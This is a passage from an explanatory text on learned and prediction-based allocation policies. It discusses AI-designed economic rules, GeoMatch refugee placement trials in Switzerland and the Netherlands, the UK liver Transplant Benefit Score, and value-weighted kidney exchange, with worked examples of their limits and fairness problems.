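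Tacchetti and colleagues concede that such policies have no guarantee against strategic players, and that someone might well be able to train an artificial player to disrupt one. They add that people may change their behaviour to influence a future policy if they know it will be trained on what they do. Another problem is that the virtual players imitate people under old rules, and people may behave differently under a new one. The team addresses this by repeating the cycle of collecting data, training and testing. In one later project, they started from a random rule and, after about seven cycles, had a policy more popular than strong hand-designed ones. Repetition keeps the virtual players up to date, but it also gives strategic participants more chances to influence training.

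### Larger groups, higher stakes and minorities

Both of Koster's studies used groups of four. *Scaffolding cooperation in human groups with deep reinforcement learning* (McKee, Tacchetti and colleagues, 2023) tested a different kind of planner in larger groups (208 people in 13 groups). This planner recommended which players should be connected to each other, and did not share out resources. The cooperation rate at the end was 77.7 per cent, compared with 42.8 per cent in groups with fixed connections.

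In *Exploring cooperation mechanisms via deep reinforcement learning in network common-pool resource games*, Oin, Zou and Wang (2026) studied sharing among simulated players in large networks, where each player belongs to several overlapping pools. They too turned a learned planner into simpler rules. When some players had many more connections than others, the rule that worked best took account of connections, protecting players with few from running out and stopping those with many from accumulating too much. So a rule based only on the size of the pool may need changing for larger, uneven groups.

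The people in Koster's studies played for small sums of real money. Participants in the investment game earned up to £8, and those in the pool game averaged about £15 an hour. All came from Britain or the United States. People with more to lose might contribute less or search harder for ways to exploit the rule. Koster and colleagues say their results are not guaranteed to hold in more realistic settings. They present the method as a way to find policies for people to consider, and would leave the final decision to elected representatives.

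A policy trained to win a majority of votes may also treat the minority badly, and the same problem arises when developers train AI on many people's preferences. In DeepMind's announcement of the investment study, Koster and colleagues reply that the better-off were the minority in their game, as they are in most societies. They accept that the method could unfairly favour a majority elsewhere and suggest adding protections for particular groups to the training objective, but they did not test any.

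The game also gave its minority unusual power, because the head often supplied a large part of the fund and a policy that neglected the head made the tails poorer too. A minority that contributes little the majority needs, such as people too ill to work, could not defend itself by withdrawing, and a policy trained only to win votes would be much less likely to protect it.

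## Placing refugees by predicted employment

When a government decides which part of the country refugees will live in, they can't vote against the policy or withhold coins, as the players in Koster's games could. Switzerland spreads refugees over its 26 cantons in proportion to population and ignores where they want to go, except in narrow cases such as close family ties or medical needs. Where refugees first settle has a lasting effect on whether they find work, but officials usually can't tell where a particular family would do best.

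GeoMatch, a tool from the Immigration Policy Lab at Stanford University and ETH Zurich, recommends placements based on how earlier refugees fared. It is a learned policy that predicts first and optimises afterwards. In September 2026 its developers published the results of a randomised trial in Switzerland.

### From records to a recommendation

The method comes from Bansak, Ferwerda and colleagues (2018), in *Improving refugee integration through data-driven algorithmic assignment*, and has three stages.

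1. For each location, a computer fits a separate model to the records of refugees who settled there. The model predicts a new arrival's chance of finding work in that location from facts such as age, gender, country of origin and languages.
2. Families move together, so the tool combines the chances of a family's members into one score for each location.
3. An optimiser finds the placement of all the families that gives the highest total score without exceeding any location's capacity.

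Each location has its own model, so the same characteristic can affect predicted employment more in one place than in another. In the Swiss data, for example, speaking French helped African refugees more in French-speaking cantons than in German-speaking ones.

If $a_{ij}$ is the predicted chance that person $i$ finds work in location $j$, the study's preferred score for family $g$ is

$$y_{gj} = 1-\prod_{i\in g}(1-a_{ij}).$$

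This is the chance that at least one member finds work, assuming the members' chances are independent. Other scores can rank places differently. Suppose one partner in a couple has a 0.6 chance of work in one town and the other has a 0.05 chance, while in a second town each has a 0.35 chance. The chance that at least one of them finds work is higher in the first town, 0.62 against 0.58, but the average of their chances is higher in the second, 0.35 against 0.325. The Swiss authorities chose the average for their trial.

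The optimiser then solves

$$\max_z \sum_{g,j} y_{gj}\,z_{gj} \quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_j z_{gj}=1 \text{ for every } g, \qquad \sum_g z_{gj}\le c_j \text{ for every } j,$$

where $z_{gj}$ is 1 if family $g$ goes to location $j$ and 0 otherwise, and $c_j$ is the number of families that $j$ can take.

In practice, officials have to place families as they arrive, before they know who will come next. Bansak and Paulson (2024), in *Outcome-Driven Dynamic Refugee Assignment with Allocation Balancing*, describe the rule that the Swiss trial used. It simulates the families likely to arrive later and recommends the location that least disrupts the best plan for them. On past data, the rule came close to the employment that an optimiser given all the arrivals in advance could have achieved. But it sent families to some locations in bursts, so Bansak and Paulson also propose a version that spreads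 arrivals more evenly, with a small loss in predicted employment.

### Gains in a back-test

The 2018 study tested the method on past arrivals by fitting the models to earlier refugees, then using them to reassign a later group who had been free to go anywhere. Each location received as many families as it had in reality.

| | United States | Switzerland |
|---|---|---|
| Working-age refugees in the data | 33,782 (2011–16) | 22,159 (1999–2013) |
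| Test group | 919 arrivals in the third quarter of 2016 | 888 arrivals in 2013 |
| Outcome | in work 90 days after arrival | in work at the end of the third calendar year |
| Actual placement | 34% | 15% |
| Optimised placement (predicted) | 48% | 26% |

The predicted gains in employment are 41 per cent in the United States and 73 per cent in Switzerland. The last row of the table contains model predictions, because most of these refugees never lived in the places the optimiser assigned them.

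Such predictions tend to be too high even if the models are right on average. Suppose a refugee has a 0.3 chance of work in each of ten towns, so placement makes no difference. If the model's estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 0.1, the highest of the ten estimates will average about 0.45. A back-test would then show a rise from 30 to 45 per cent where no gain is possible. Statisticians call this the winner's curse. Real errors may be smaller, and capacity limits stop the optimiser from always picking the highest estimate, but the bias is still upward.

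*Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) uses refugee placement as a case study. It describes back-tests that used the same model to choose the placements and to fill in the missing outcomes. The reported gains were 20 to 40 per cent.

The problem would disappear if the predictions were perfectly calibrated, meaning roughly that among people with a predicted chance of 0.4, 40 per cent find work. *Matchings, Predictions and Counterfactual Harm in Refugee Resettlement Processes* (2024) proves that maximising predicted employment is then as good as any other way of using the same predictions. However, the predictions have to be calibrated for the families the optimiser assigns to a town, and a model can be right about a town's refugees as a whole but too optimistic about those families.

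A back-test also can't show how officials will respond to the recommendations, whether refugees will take jobs from each other, or what happens when the economy changes. Bansak and Ferwerda's team acknowledged that they had not tested the method on new arrivals and called for a randomised trial.

### The Swiss trial

*AI-based matching improves refugee employment in a double-blind randomized trial* (Bansak, Hainmueller and colleagues, 2026) reports on 2,000 families whom the Swiss authorities placed between January 2020 and June 2023. Most of these families consisted of one person. Half of the families, chosen at random, got a recommendation from GeoMatch. For the other half, the software picked a canton at random from those with room, which is close to normal Swiss practice. Placement officers did not know which method had produced each recommendation, and they followed about 97 per cent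 of the recommendations.

In every canton, the two halves of the trial had the same number of places for each nationality group. GeoMatch therefore could not gain by sending more people to cantons with plenty of jobs, so any improvement had to come from better matches between families and cantons.

In the table, a family is in work if at least one adult has a job. Effects are in percentage points, with 95 per cent confidence intervals in brackets.

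| Families placed in | Share of months worked over three years, random placement | Effect of GeoMatch | In work in month 36, random placement | Effect of GeoMatch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020–23 | 22.3% | +2.2 (0.05 to 4.3) | 47.7% | +5.2 (1.1 to 9.2) |
| 2021–23 | 22.0% | +2.7 (0.4 to 5.0) | 47.4% | +5.2 (0.8 to 9.6) |
| 2022–23 | 22.3% | +3.9 (1.1 to 6.7) | 48.4% | +5.5 (0.2 to 10.8) |

The researchers had named the effect on months worked for all families as their main test. This effect is positive but only just distinguishable from zero. Counting each adult separately gives an effect of 1.95 points, with an interval that includes zero. GeoMatch seems mainly to have helped people stay employed longer. The share of families in which somebody held one job for at least six months rose by 5.6 points, while the effect on whether anybody worked at all was smaller and could be due to chance.

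The families placed in 2020 and 2021 showed no clear gain in months worked. Bansak and colleagues attribute this to the pandemic, which would make it a case of distribution shift. The models were trained on data from before the pandemic closed restaurants and hotels, where many refugees find their first jobs. The researchers had not planned to compare years, but before seeing the results they had warned in their registered plan that the pandemic might weaken the predictions.

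At month 36, however, the effect is nearly the same in all three rows, which implies that the families placed in 2020 and 2021 had also gained between 4 and 5 points by then. With fewer than 800 families, that estimate is very uncertain, but it fits a slightly different explanation, that the recommended cantons were good choices that helped only once the economy had recovered.

The 2018 back-test predicted a gain of 11 points in Switzerland. The most comparable figure from the trial, for individual adults in month 36, is 4.6. The winner's curse may explain part of the difference, but the trial also ran under tighter limits. The back-test had no nationality quotas, so it could send people to cantons where their compatriots tended to do well, and it placed a whole year's arrivals at once. For the families placed in 2022 and 2023, the version in the trial predicted a gain of 3.0 points in months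 worked, less than the actual gain of 3.9.

Bansak and colleagues estimate that each adult placed by GeoMatch saved the public about 1,300 Swiss francs over three years, after subtracting an assumed 50 francs in running costs. The estimate leaves out the cost of developing the tool. It may also be too high for a national programme, because many more refugees with similar profiles would be looking for the same jobs in the same cantons.

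### Hiding a skill to get a better town

Although refugees submit no rankings to GeoMatch, they can still influence their placement if they supply some of the facts behind the predictions.

Suppose towns X and Y each have room for one family. Family A has a 0.5 chance of finding work in X and a 0.3 chance in Y. Family B has a 0.6 chance in X and a 0.2 chance in Y.

| Placement | Total with A's true facts | Total if A lowers its predicted chance in Y to 0.05 |
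|---|---|---|
| A to X, B to Y | 0.5 + 0.2 = 0.7 | 0.5 + 0.2 = 0.7 |
| A to Y, B to X | 0.3 + 0.6 = 0.9 | 0.05 + 0.6 = 0.65 |

If A reports truthfully, the optimiser sends A to Y. If A hides a skill useful mainly in Y, the optimiser sends A to X. A's actual chance of work rises from 0.3 to 0.5, but B's falls from 0.6 to 0.2. The policy is therefore not strategyproof with respect to the information it uses.

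The optimiser sends A to X only if A's predicted chance of employment there exceeds A's chance in Y by more than 0.4, the difference for B. A therefore gains nothing by appearing equally more or less employable in both towns, and a lie can help only if it changes the difference between them. For instance, a French speaker with friends in Zurich might benefit from hiding that they speak French.

This kind of lie was difficult in the Swiss trial because the model used only gender, age, marital status, family size, arrival date, nationality and native language, which were already in the asylum register. A false nationality could also put a claim for protection at risk. Refugees did not know which method produced their placement, so the trial could not show how people behave once they know their answers affect where they live.

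The risk is greater when the inputs come from an interview, as some do in the Netherlands, where staff ask about education and work experience. Few refugees could work out on their own which answer leads to which town, because placements also depend on the other families. But advisers who see many cases could notice patterns and pass them on, as the parents' group in Boston did.

Bansak and colleagues consider the lack of data on education, occupation and work history a major limitation of the Swiss tool. This information would probably improve the predictions, but officials often can't check it, especially for people who fled without papers.

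### The dispute over the Dutch pilot

WODC's *Een passende plek voor statushouders?* (2024) explains that recognised refugees in the Netherlands cannot choose where they live, but that since 2016 policy has been to place them where their chances of work or education are best. Staff at COA, the agency that houses asylum seekers, used their own judgement to choose these places. In 2021, COA began a project with the Immigration Policy Lab to have GeoMatch recommend one of 35 labour-market regions.

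For *GeoMatch/MisMatch*, Alajak, Burnazoglu and colleagues (2026) studied 35 documents about the project, which they and journalists from Follow the Money obtained through freedom of information requests. *GeoMatch/MisMatch* argues that COA should reconsider using the tool, partly because it maximises total employment and not each refugee's own prospects. The tool does maximise total employment at the expense of some refugees' prospects, as the example of families A and B shows. In Utrecht University's *COA uses algorithm to place status holders across the country*, Alajak goes further and says that a place in a region goes to whoever has even a slightly higher chance of earning more there, so people with few opportunities end up in regions with poor prospects.

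Maximising total expected employment can leave people with poor prospects better or worse off, depending on the data. Suppose a strong region and a weak one have one place each. A nurse has a 0.8 chance of work in the strong region and 0.7 in the weak one, while a farm worker has 0.3 and 0.05. The expected number employed is 1.0 if the farm worker gets the strong region and 0.85 if the nurse does, so the optimiser gives it to the farm worker. If the nurse's chance in the weak region were only 0.4, the nurse would get the strong one. In the American back-test, predicted chances rose even among those least likely to find work. In the Swiss trial, 34.4 per cent of families placed under GeoMatch in 2022 and 2023 had no work at all in three years, compared with 39.0 per cent of those placed at random. These group comparisons can't show whether particular families would have done better without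 the tool.

The critics' second concern is discrimination. In the models for the 35 regions, age, country of origin, language, marital status and the date of placement strongly influenced the predictions, while work experience in particular industries had little influence. Alajak and colleagues conclude that the tool does not meaningfully match people by skill. The evidence for this is weaker than it looks, because experience that few refugees have will rank low even if it matters a great deal to those few, and a factor that changes everyone's chances equally in all regions does not affect who goes where. Still, two people with the same skills could go to different regions because of their nationality. The consultancy Berenschot had already warned COA in an assessment that country of birth and language can act as proxies for ethnicity or religion.

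The choice of outcome is also open to criticism. The Dutch model predicts whether somebody finds any job within a year of moving in, so a job that lasts one day counts as a success. The data also leave out the refugees who moved on to another region, about a fifth of those in the Netherlands, so the model can't learn from the bad placements among them.

Finally, Alajak and colleagues find that neither refugees nor staff can properly contest a recommendation. After the interview, GeoMatch suggests three regions, a staff member can add up to three more, and someone else makes the final choice. Staff can't see which facts influenced the predictions, and refugees have no direct say in the decision. The researchers based these findings on documents and did not interview refugees or caseworkers.

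COA had described its safeguards before the article appeared, in the Algorithm Register's *Promising Link with GeoMatch* (2024). According to the entry, an employee makes the decision, taking into account where the refugee has a social network and would like to live. Employees who depart from the tool's advice record the reason. COA also planned monthly checks for discrimination, and says it uses data on ethnicity and religion only for checking. These safeguards answer only part of the criticism. An employee who knows that a refugee's sister lives in Utrecht can overrule the tool, but can't spot a mistake in the prediction without seeing why the tool suggested Groningen.

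The Swiss results don't show whether the Dutch tool works either. GeoMatch improved on random placement in Switzerland, but in the Netherlands it has to improve on placements by staff who were already trying to match refugees to jobs.

### Letting refugees choose

A government could instead ask refugees where they want to live. They may know things that aren't in the records, such as who would help them find a job. Bansak and Ferwerda's team relied on records partly because nobody had systematically collected refugees' preferences.

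*Matching Mechanisms for Refugee Resettlement* (Delacrétaz, Kominers and Teytelboym, 2023) proposes four mechanisms based on families' preferences, some of which also consider host communities' priorities. Families are harder to place than schoolchildren because they differ in size and need different services, and a town may run short of beds, school places or language classes.

Deferred acceptance (DA) can fail simply because families differ in size. Suppose a town has two beds and gives priority first to a single woman, then to a couple, and then to a single man. If the man applies first and the couple second, the town rejects him to make room for them. If the woman then applies, the couple has to leave, and a bed the man could have had is left empty. As with couples in the doctors' match, the town has reason to regret an earlier rejection. Delacrétaz and colleagues use theory and simulations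 to argue that mechanisms designed for families of different sizes can improve efficiency, respect communities' priorities and encourage refugees to report their preferences honestly.

*Combining Outcome-Based and Preference-Based Matching* (Acharya, Bansak and Hainmueller, 2019) combines refugees' choices with predicted employment. Its constrained priority mechanism is a serial dictatorship, in which families choose towns in turn, but the government sets a minimum for average predicted employment. Before each family chooses, an optimiser tests every town that still has room. It keeps earlier choices fixed, puts the family in that town, and places the families still waiting so as to maximise predicted employment. If the resulting average reaches the minimum, the family may choose the town.

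In this example, three towns have one place each, and the families choose in the order A, B, C.

| | Predicted chance in X | in Y | in Z | First choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.4 | X |
| B | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.3 | Y |
| C | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.2 | Z |

Suppose the floor is an average of 0.35, or a total of 1.05. If A takes X, the best placement of the others is B in Z and C in Y. The total is then 1.1, which meets the floor, so A gets X. If B took Y, C would have to go to Z and the total would be only 0.9, so B gets Z and C gets Y.

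| Rule | Placement | Total |
|---|---|---|
| No floor | A–X, B–Y, C–Z | 0.9 |
| Floor of 1.05 | A–X, B–Z, C–Y | 1.1 |
| Highest predicted employment | A–Z, B–X, C–Y | 1.3 |

Each family gets the town it ranks highest among those that pass the check. Its ranking doesn't affect which towns pass, so ranking them honestly is always its best strategy. If the floor is achievable at the start, at least one town always passes, because the check on the previous family's choice has already found a way to place everybody left and still meet the floor. The result is also efficient among placements that meet the floor, since a family could do better only if the floor were missed or somebody who chose earlier were made worse off.

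The floor applies to the average, so it does not protect any particular family from a placement with poor prospects. The government also has to decide how much employment to give up to allow refugees more choice. Acharya and colleagues illustrate the mechanism with American data, using the chance that someone in the household finds work within 90 days. They point out that an agency already using predictions would only need to ask refugees for their rankings. But if families arrive one at a time, the agency would also need to simulate later arrivals, as the Swiss tool does, and could meet the floor only in expectation.

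As with NeuralSD, the proof of strategyproofness covers only people's rankings, not the facts they supply. In the two-family example, suppose the floor is a total of 0.8 and A chooses first. A wants X but can't have it, because the predicted total would be 0.7. If A exaggerates its work experience and this raises its predicted chance of employment in X from 0.5 to 0.65, the predicted total becomes 0.85 and A gets X. The real total is still 0.7, below the floor that the government thinks it has met.

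## Allocating donor livers and kidneys

Since March 2018, statistical predictions have determined which patients are first in line for many of the livers donated in the United Kingdom. As with refugee placement, a model predicts how each person would fare and a fixed rule converts the predictions into an allocation, but here patients who don't receive a liver may die. In kidney exchange, researchers have tried a much smaller role for learning, using learned weights only to choose among plans that already provide as many transplants as possible.

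### The Transplant Benefit Score

Hospitals used to receive livers from their own region and choose the patient, usually by need. In 2013 NHS Blood and Transplant (NHSBT), which runs organ donation in the UK, asked a working group to find the system with the fewest deaths on the waiting list and the longest survival after joining the list. The group chose to rank patients by benefit. NHSBT's *Deceased Donor Liver Distribution and Allocation* (2025) defines a patient's Transplant Benefit Score as how long they can expect to live with the liver on offer minus how long they can expect to live without a transplant. The patient with the highest score gets the first offer.

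Two models supply the predictions, one for survival on the waiting list and one for survival after a transplant. They use 16 facts about the patient, such as age, diagnosis and blood tests, and six about the donor. Both are regressions fitted to past patients' records, not neural networks. Each starts from a curve $S_0(t)$, the chance that a reference patient is still alive after time $t$. In the original waiting-list model for people without cancer, the reference patient was a 51-year-old man with alcohol-related liver disease. For a patient with characteristics $x_1, \dots, x_k$, the curve becomes

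$$S(t) = S_0(t)^{\exp(\beta_1x_1+\dots+\beta_kx_k)},$$

where the coefficients $\beta$ come from the records. If the exponent is 2 and the reference patient has a 0.8 chance of surviving a year, this patient's chance is 0.8² = 0.64. The score is the area between a patient's two curves over five years, measured in days:

$$\text{score} = \int_0^{5\text{ years}} \big[S_{\text{with}}(t) - S_{\text{without}}(t)\big]\,dt.$$

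The score decides only some cases. The most urgent patients and some children come first. The scheme then randomly reserves 10 per cent of the remaining livers for people with certain less common conditions and ranks those people by waiting time. Hospitals still choose who gets a liver from a donor whose heart had stopped. According to figures in NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme Ninety Month Review*, about 2,400 of the 6,600 transplants in the scheme's first seven and a half years came from offers to patients ranked by the score.

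### Only five years count

The designers stopped at five years because longer follow-up data were not readily available. To see the effect of this cutoff, suppose we knew exactly how long two patients would live.

| | 30-year-old | 65-year-old |
|---|---|---|
| Years of life without a transplant | 3 | 1 |
| Years of life with one | 35 | 12 |
| Years gained | 32 | 11 |
| Years gained within the five-year limit | 2 | 4 |

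The 30-year-old would gain almost three times as much life but ranks second. Someone who can expect to live $u$ of the next five years without a transplant cannot score more than $5-u$ years, however long the new liver would last. The 30-year-old would overtake the 65-year-old only after becoming so ill that they had less than a year to live.

Real scores follow this pattern. Researchers modelled the scores of 1,808 people assessed at the Edinburgh transplant unit, adding synthetic data where needed. By the standard blood-test measures, patients aged 60 or over were as ill as those aged 25 to 49. The table gives the median number of days for each group.

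| | Aged 25–49 | Aged 60 or over |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted survival without a transplant | 861 | 263 |
| Predicted survival with one | 1,573 | 1,599 |
| Transplant Benefit Score | 706 | 1,317 |

Over five years (1,826 days), even a perfect transplant could add only 965 days to the score of a younger patient with 861 days to live, well below the older group's median. Some older patients could score high enough for a likely offer while still too healthy to qualify for the waiting list, whereas many younger patients had to be severely ill to score that high.

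In *Does the UK’s liver transplant matching algorithm systematically exclude younger patients?*, Narayanan, Wang and colleagues quote a liver specialist who told the *Financial Times* that nobody under 45 could score high enough to get priority, no matter how ill. NHSBT replied that this was wrong, and that over three financial years 133 people aged 17 to 39 had received a liver because the score ranked them first, while another 285 had received one by other routes. These figures disprove the claim that younger patients had no chance, but they don't show whether their chances were fair. At one point younger patients were waiting 156 days longer on average than those over 60, according to NHS figures that TechInformed took from a BBC report.

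Giving older patients priority, as the score does, should prevent more deaths on the waiting list if they really do die sooner without a transplant. Death rates on the list have become similar across age groups since the scheme began. But the working group was also meant to maximise survival, and a five-year limit serves that goal badly.

### Fewer deaths, for uncertain reasons

Allen, Taylor and colleagues, in *Transplant benefit-based offering of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom*, found that deaths on the waiting list fell significantly in the scheme's first two years, while survival after transplants did not worsen. Results in later years were more mixed. Before the scheme, 10 to 11 per cent of adults without super-urgent status died or became too ill for a transplant within a year of joining the list. Since then, a period that includes the pandemic, the yearly figure has varied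 between 6 and 12 per cent.

The improvement may have causes other than better predictions. The UK began sharing these livers nationally when it introduced the score, so patients in regions with too few livers gained access to more. Narayanan and colleagues point out that most groups are predicted to survive about four and a half of the five years after a transplant. Predicted survival after a transplant therefore hardly affects the ranking, and the score mostly measures how soon patients would die without a liver. The old system also tried to measure need, so the new one may just measure it better. A before-and-after comparison can't separate these effects, as a randomised trial like the one in Switzerland could have.

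### The cancer patients who seemed to live longer

The model for survival on the waiting list implausibly predicted that a patient with liver cancer would live longer without a transplant than an otherwise identical patient without cancer. Cancer patients were 21 per cent of the waiting list in 2018–19 but received 12 per cent of the transplants. Attia, Rowe and Harrison (2023), in *Implausible algorithm output in UK liver transplantation allocation scheme*, used the episode to argue for more transparency.

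Statisticians at NHS Blood and Transplant (NHSBT) had already traced much of the trouble to the reference curves. Their November 2021 paper, *National Liver Offering Scheme*, explains that patients with and without cancer had separate models, and that each curve moved up or down depending on which year's patients served as the reference. The models had to predict five years ahead, but few deaths were on record more than two years after listing, because by then most people had died, received a liver or left the list.

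The statisticians replayed 2018–19 with 14 versions of the models. The share of livers for which a cancer patient ranked first ranged from 2 to 24 per cent, but the number of patients who died or became too ill for a transplant stayed between 42 and 52, compared with 61 in reality. This total therefore gave almost no sign of how differently the versions ranked cancer patients.

The four versions estimated to produce the most years of life were also the only ones that ranked cancer patients first for less than 10 per cent of livers. NHSBT's working group rejected all four for that reason. It recommended a version that used reference curves based on published survival figures and ranked cancer patients first for 15 per cent of livers. NHSBT updated the score in October 2022.

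In the simulation of the recommended version, the correction reduced younger patients' share of the livers. People aged 60 or over received 45 per cent, up from 38 per cent in reality, although they made up only a third of the list. NHSBT says this is because cancer patients, who gained fairer access, tend to be older.

### Which errors could a proof have caught?

The cancer problem was an error in prediction. The five-year limit is an error in the objective, so better predictions would not remove it. In the table of two patients, the 30-year-old came second even with perfect knowledge of how long each would live.

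The objective also omits quality of life. In PSC Support's *NLOS Review* (2025), seven patient groups describe people who survived years on the list too ill to work or sleep, some with suicidal thoughts. A score that counts only days alive counts those years the same as healthy ones, so it understates how much a transplant would help these patients. But Narayanan and colleagues warn that adjusting for quality of life can lower the priority of disabled people.

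Errors in the data can cause both other kinds of error. The shortage of recorded deaths made the predictions unreliable, and the lack of long follow-up led the designers to choose the five-year limit. For the same reason, the age gap may have more than one cause. If the records make young people's survival on the waiting list look longer than it is, younger patients lose out even by the five-year standard.

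It would be easy to prove that the scheme always ranks patients in order of their scores, but this was true throughout and proving it would have revealed none of these problems. A more specific requirement could have exposed the cancer error, if someone had thought of it. For example, NHSBT could have required that cancer never lengthen a patient's predicted survival on the list when all other facts are the same. Because the models are simple formulas, an analyst could have searched for the patient for whom they violate this requirement most.

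The ceiling of $5-u$ years follows from the definition of the score and can be proved without data. In 2015, three years before the scheme began, a patient group warned NHSBT that the limit "diminishes the benefits for younger patients". A formal proof would have added little to this warning, because the scheme needed someone with the authority to decide that years beyond the fifth should count. A proof about the ranking rule also could not have revealed that the records held few deaths after two years.

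Formal verification would have been more useful against a mistake made in September 2019. While updating its kidney and pancreas schemes, NHSBT accidentally introduced an untested change to the liver scheme. For eight days, the change affected how many patients appeared on the ranked lists. A checked proof that the software followed the published rule would have ruled out the error, though ordinary testing might have caught it too.

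### The scheme under review

In April 2025, as part of a formal review of the scheme, the seven patient groups asked NHSBT to submit the score to peer review, explain it openly, and reconsider the five-year limit now that more data existed. In September, PSC Support, a charity for people with primary sclerosing cholangitis, a liver disease that often starts in early adulthood, commented on the review's draft. According to the charity's *NLOS*, the draft recommended that a revised scheme not use age as an unadjusted variable. It also proposed a tool for patients to calculate their own priority, a right of appeal, and a score based on need, possibly including quality of life. The present score already measures mostly need, so basing it on need is a smaller change than it sounds.

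In December 2025, Manas (2025) announced in *Medical Director Bulletin* that the review was complete. Ian Rowe, who co-wrote the 2023 criticism, and Lisa Mumford were to lead the work of putting the changes into practice. The existing score stays in use until the changes take effect. The patient group PSC Support complained that some changes agreed more than five years earlier had still not been made.

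### Finding the largest set of kidney swaps

People can live with one kidney, so patients who need one sometimes have a friend or relative willing to give theirs. If the two are incompatible, the pair can join an exchange and trade donors with other pairs. Here are four pairs, with their blood types:

| Pair | Patient | Donor |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | AB | O |
| 2 | O | A |
| 3 | A | AB |
| 4 | O | AB |

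Pair 1's donor can give to pair 2's patient, pair 2's donor to pair 3's patient, and pair 3's donor to pair 1's patient, making a cycle of three transplants. Pair 1 needs the exchange because its own patient and donor are incompatible for a reason other than blood type. Alternatively, pairs 1 and 4 could trade with each other, which gives only two transplants.

All the operations in a cycle happen at the same time, so no donor can back out after their own patient has received a kidney. Exchanges therefore limit cycles to two, three or four pairs. Many also use chains, which start with a donor who has no patient of their own. An optimiser lists the permitted cycles and chains, then picks the combination that gives the most transplants without using any pair twice. When cycles of three or more pairs are allowed, this problem is at least as hard as the NP-complete ones in the doctors' match,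 but software can solve it for real exchanges.

Several combinations often produce the same number of transplants. Suppose a patient with type A blood has a type B donor, and two patients with type B blood each have a type A donor. Only one of those two can trade with the first pair, and either choice produces two transplants. Ordinary software picks one for reasons unrelated to the patients. In *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values*, Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues (2020) asked whether the software could choose according to what people think is right.

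### Learning weights from people's choices

The researchers first asked 100 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, which facts about patients should morally count in a kidney policy and which should not. Age was the most popular, with 80 answers for and 10 against. Aspects of health that people can control, such as drinking, came second, and other aspects of health came third. The instructions had named age as an example, which probably raised its count.

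Next, 289 other people chose between imaginary patients who were 30 or 70 years old, had taken one alcoholic drink a month or five a day before diagnosis, and had either skin cancer in remission or no other major health problem. These facts make eight kinds of patient and 28 possible pairs. Everybody judged all 28, which gave 8,092 choices. Freedman and colleagues then fitted a score $p_i$ for each kind of patient so that the chance of people choosing $i$ over $j$ would be close to

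$$\frac{p_i}{p_i+p_j}.$$

| Age | Drinking | Skin cancer in remission | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | rare | no | 1.000 |
| 30 | rare | yes | 0.236 |
| 30 | frequent | no | 0.103 |
| 70 | rare | no | 0.070 |
| 30 | frequent | yes | 0.036 |
| 70 | rare | yes | 0.024 |
| 70 | frequent | no | 0.011 |
| 70 | frequent | yes | 0.003 |

By these scores, about 93 per cent of people would choose a healthy 30-year-old who rarely drank over a 70-year-old who was otherwise the same. The British liver score tends to favour older patients instead, although the organs and the circumstances differ.

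The optimiser uses the scores in a second step. It first finds $Q$, the largest possible number of transplants, without using the scores. Write $x_c = 1$ if the plan includes cycle $c$ and 0 if not, $|c|$ for the number of pairs in the cycle, and $w_v$ for the score of the patient in pair $v$. It then solves

$$\max_x \sum_c \Big(\sum_{v\in c} w_v\Big)x_c \quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_c |c|\,x_c \ge Q,$$

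again using each pair at most once.

Freedman and colleagues compared this method with ordinary software in 20 simulations of an exchange over five years. Each match had a 0.5 chance of leading to a transplant, because many matches fail in practice. Both methods matched about 61.7 per cent of pairs. Ordinary software matched every kind of patient at about that rate, while the new method matched those at the top of the table nearly twice as often as those at the bottom. Almost all the difference was among pairs that are hard to match because the patient has type O blood or the donor has type AB.

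### What is left to the weights

The constraint guarantees by construction that, on any given day, no set of learned scores can reduce the number of planned transplants. In the example with four pairs, the optimiser must choose the cycle of three even if the patient in pair 4 has the highest score and the others have the lowest. Freedman and colleagues had good reason to impose this limit, because their survey never asked anybody to weigh two patients of one kind against three of another, so the scores contain no evidence about such choices.

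The guarantee doesn't extend to the total over several years. Today's choice determines which pairs are still waiting tomorrow, and so how many matches will be possible then, though this made no visible difference in the simulations. The guarantee also doesn't protect individuals, since a 70-year-old with a low score could lose one tie after another. Confining learning to ties limits the damage to the total, but the outcome of a tie can still matter a great deal to a waiting patient.

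The scores also have a weakness as weights. Scores of 1.000 and 0.236 mean that most people would choose the first patient over the second, but not that saving the first is four times as important. To test whether the gaps between scores matter, Freedman and colleagues replaced the scores with nearly equal numbers in the same order, from 1 down to 0.993. The results hardly changed, so the order seems to matter much more than the size of the gaps.

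The gaps can still matter in particular cases. Suppose two plans are the same except that one includes the patients at the top and bottom of the table, while the other includes two patients from the second row. The first plan ranks higher under the original scores, with 1.003 to the second's 0.473, but the nearly equal numbers reverse the order, giving the first 1.993 and the second 1.998. Such cases must have been rare in the simulations or have cancelled out.

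This use of learning suits kidney exchange because ties are common there. The liver scheme allocates one organ at a time and calculates scores to five decimal places, so ties are unlikely and a learned tie-breaker would almost never affect the outcome. The scheme breaks any ties by registration number.

### Should strangers on the internet decide?

There are several objections to using these survey answers. Freedman and colleagues acknowledge that participants may not represent the public and were not told how skin cancer in remission affects a patient's prospects. Participants earned a dollar and took seven minutes on average, or at most 15 seconds per choice. A single score for each kind of patient also hides disagreement, which is the subject of a follow-up paper, *Aligning with Heterogeneous Preferences for Kidney Exchange* (2020).

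Using past drinking would also give patients a reason to understate it, because doctors often learn about it only from the patient, who could move up the table by reporting less. The guarantee about the number of transplants would still hold, but honest patients would lose tie-breaks to dishonest ones, and doctors would have worse information for treating everybody.

Freedman and colleagues reply that they offer the study as a demonstration and don't recommend using its weights. In their view, a real exchange should involve patients, donors, surgeons and other staff, and give whoever makes the judgements access to expert advice. They also point out that most exchanges already use weights, which committees often set without a clear method or public explanation. They add that medical training may not help anyone decide questions such as how much it should matter that a patient has small children.

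The reply is convincing as a criticism of secret weights, but a prejudice can still be unfair after a survey makes it explicit. Narayanan and colleagues doubt that any committee would want to decide how much priority patients should lose for drinking. The survey produced an answer, a score of about a tenth for an otherwise healthy 30-year-old, and nobody had to defend it.

Involving everyone affected would help with this, but it is slow. Narayanan and colleagues cite an American kidney allocation rule developed with public participation. They write that participation can reveal flaws designers miss, but that the process took a decade, during which a far worse system stayed in use.

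## Training AI on the preferences of many people

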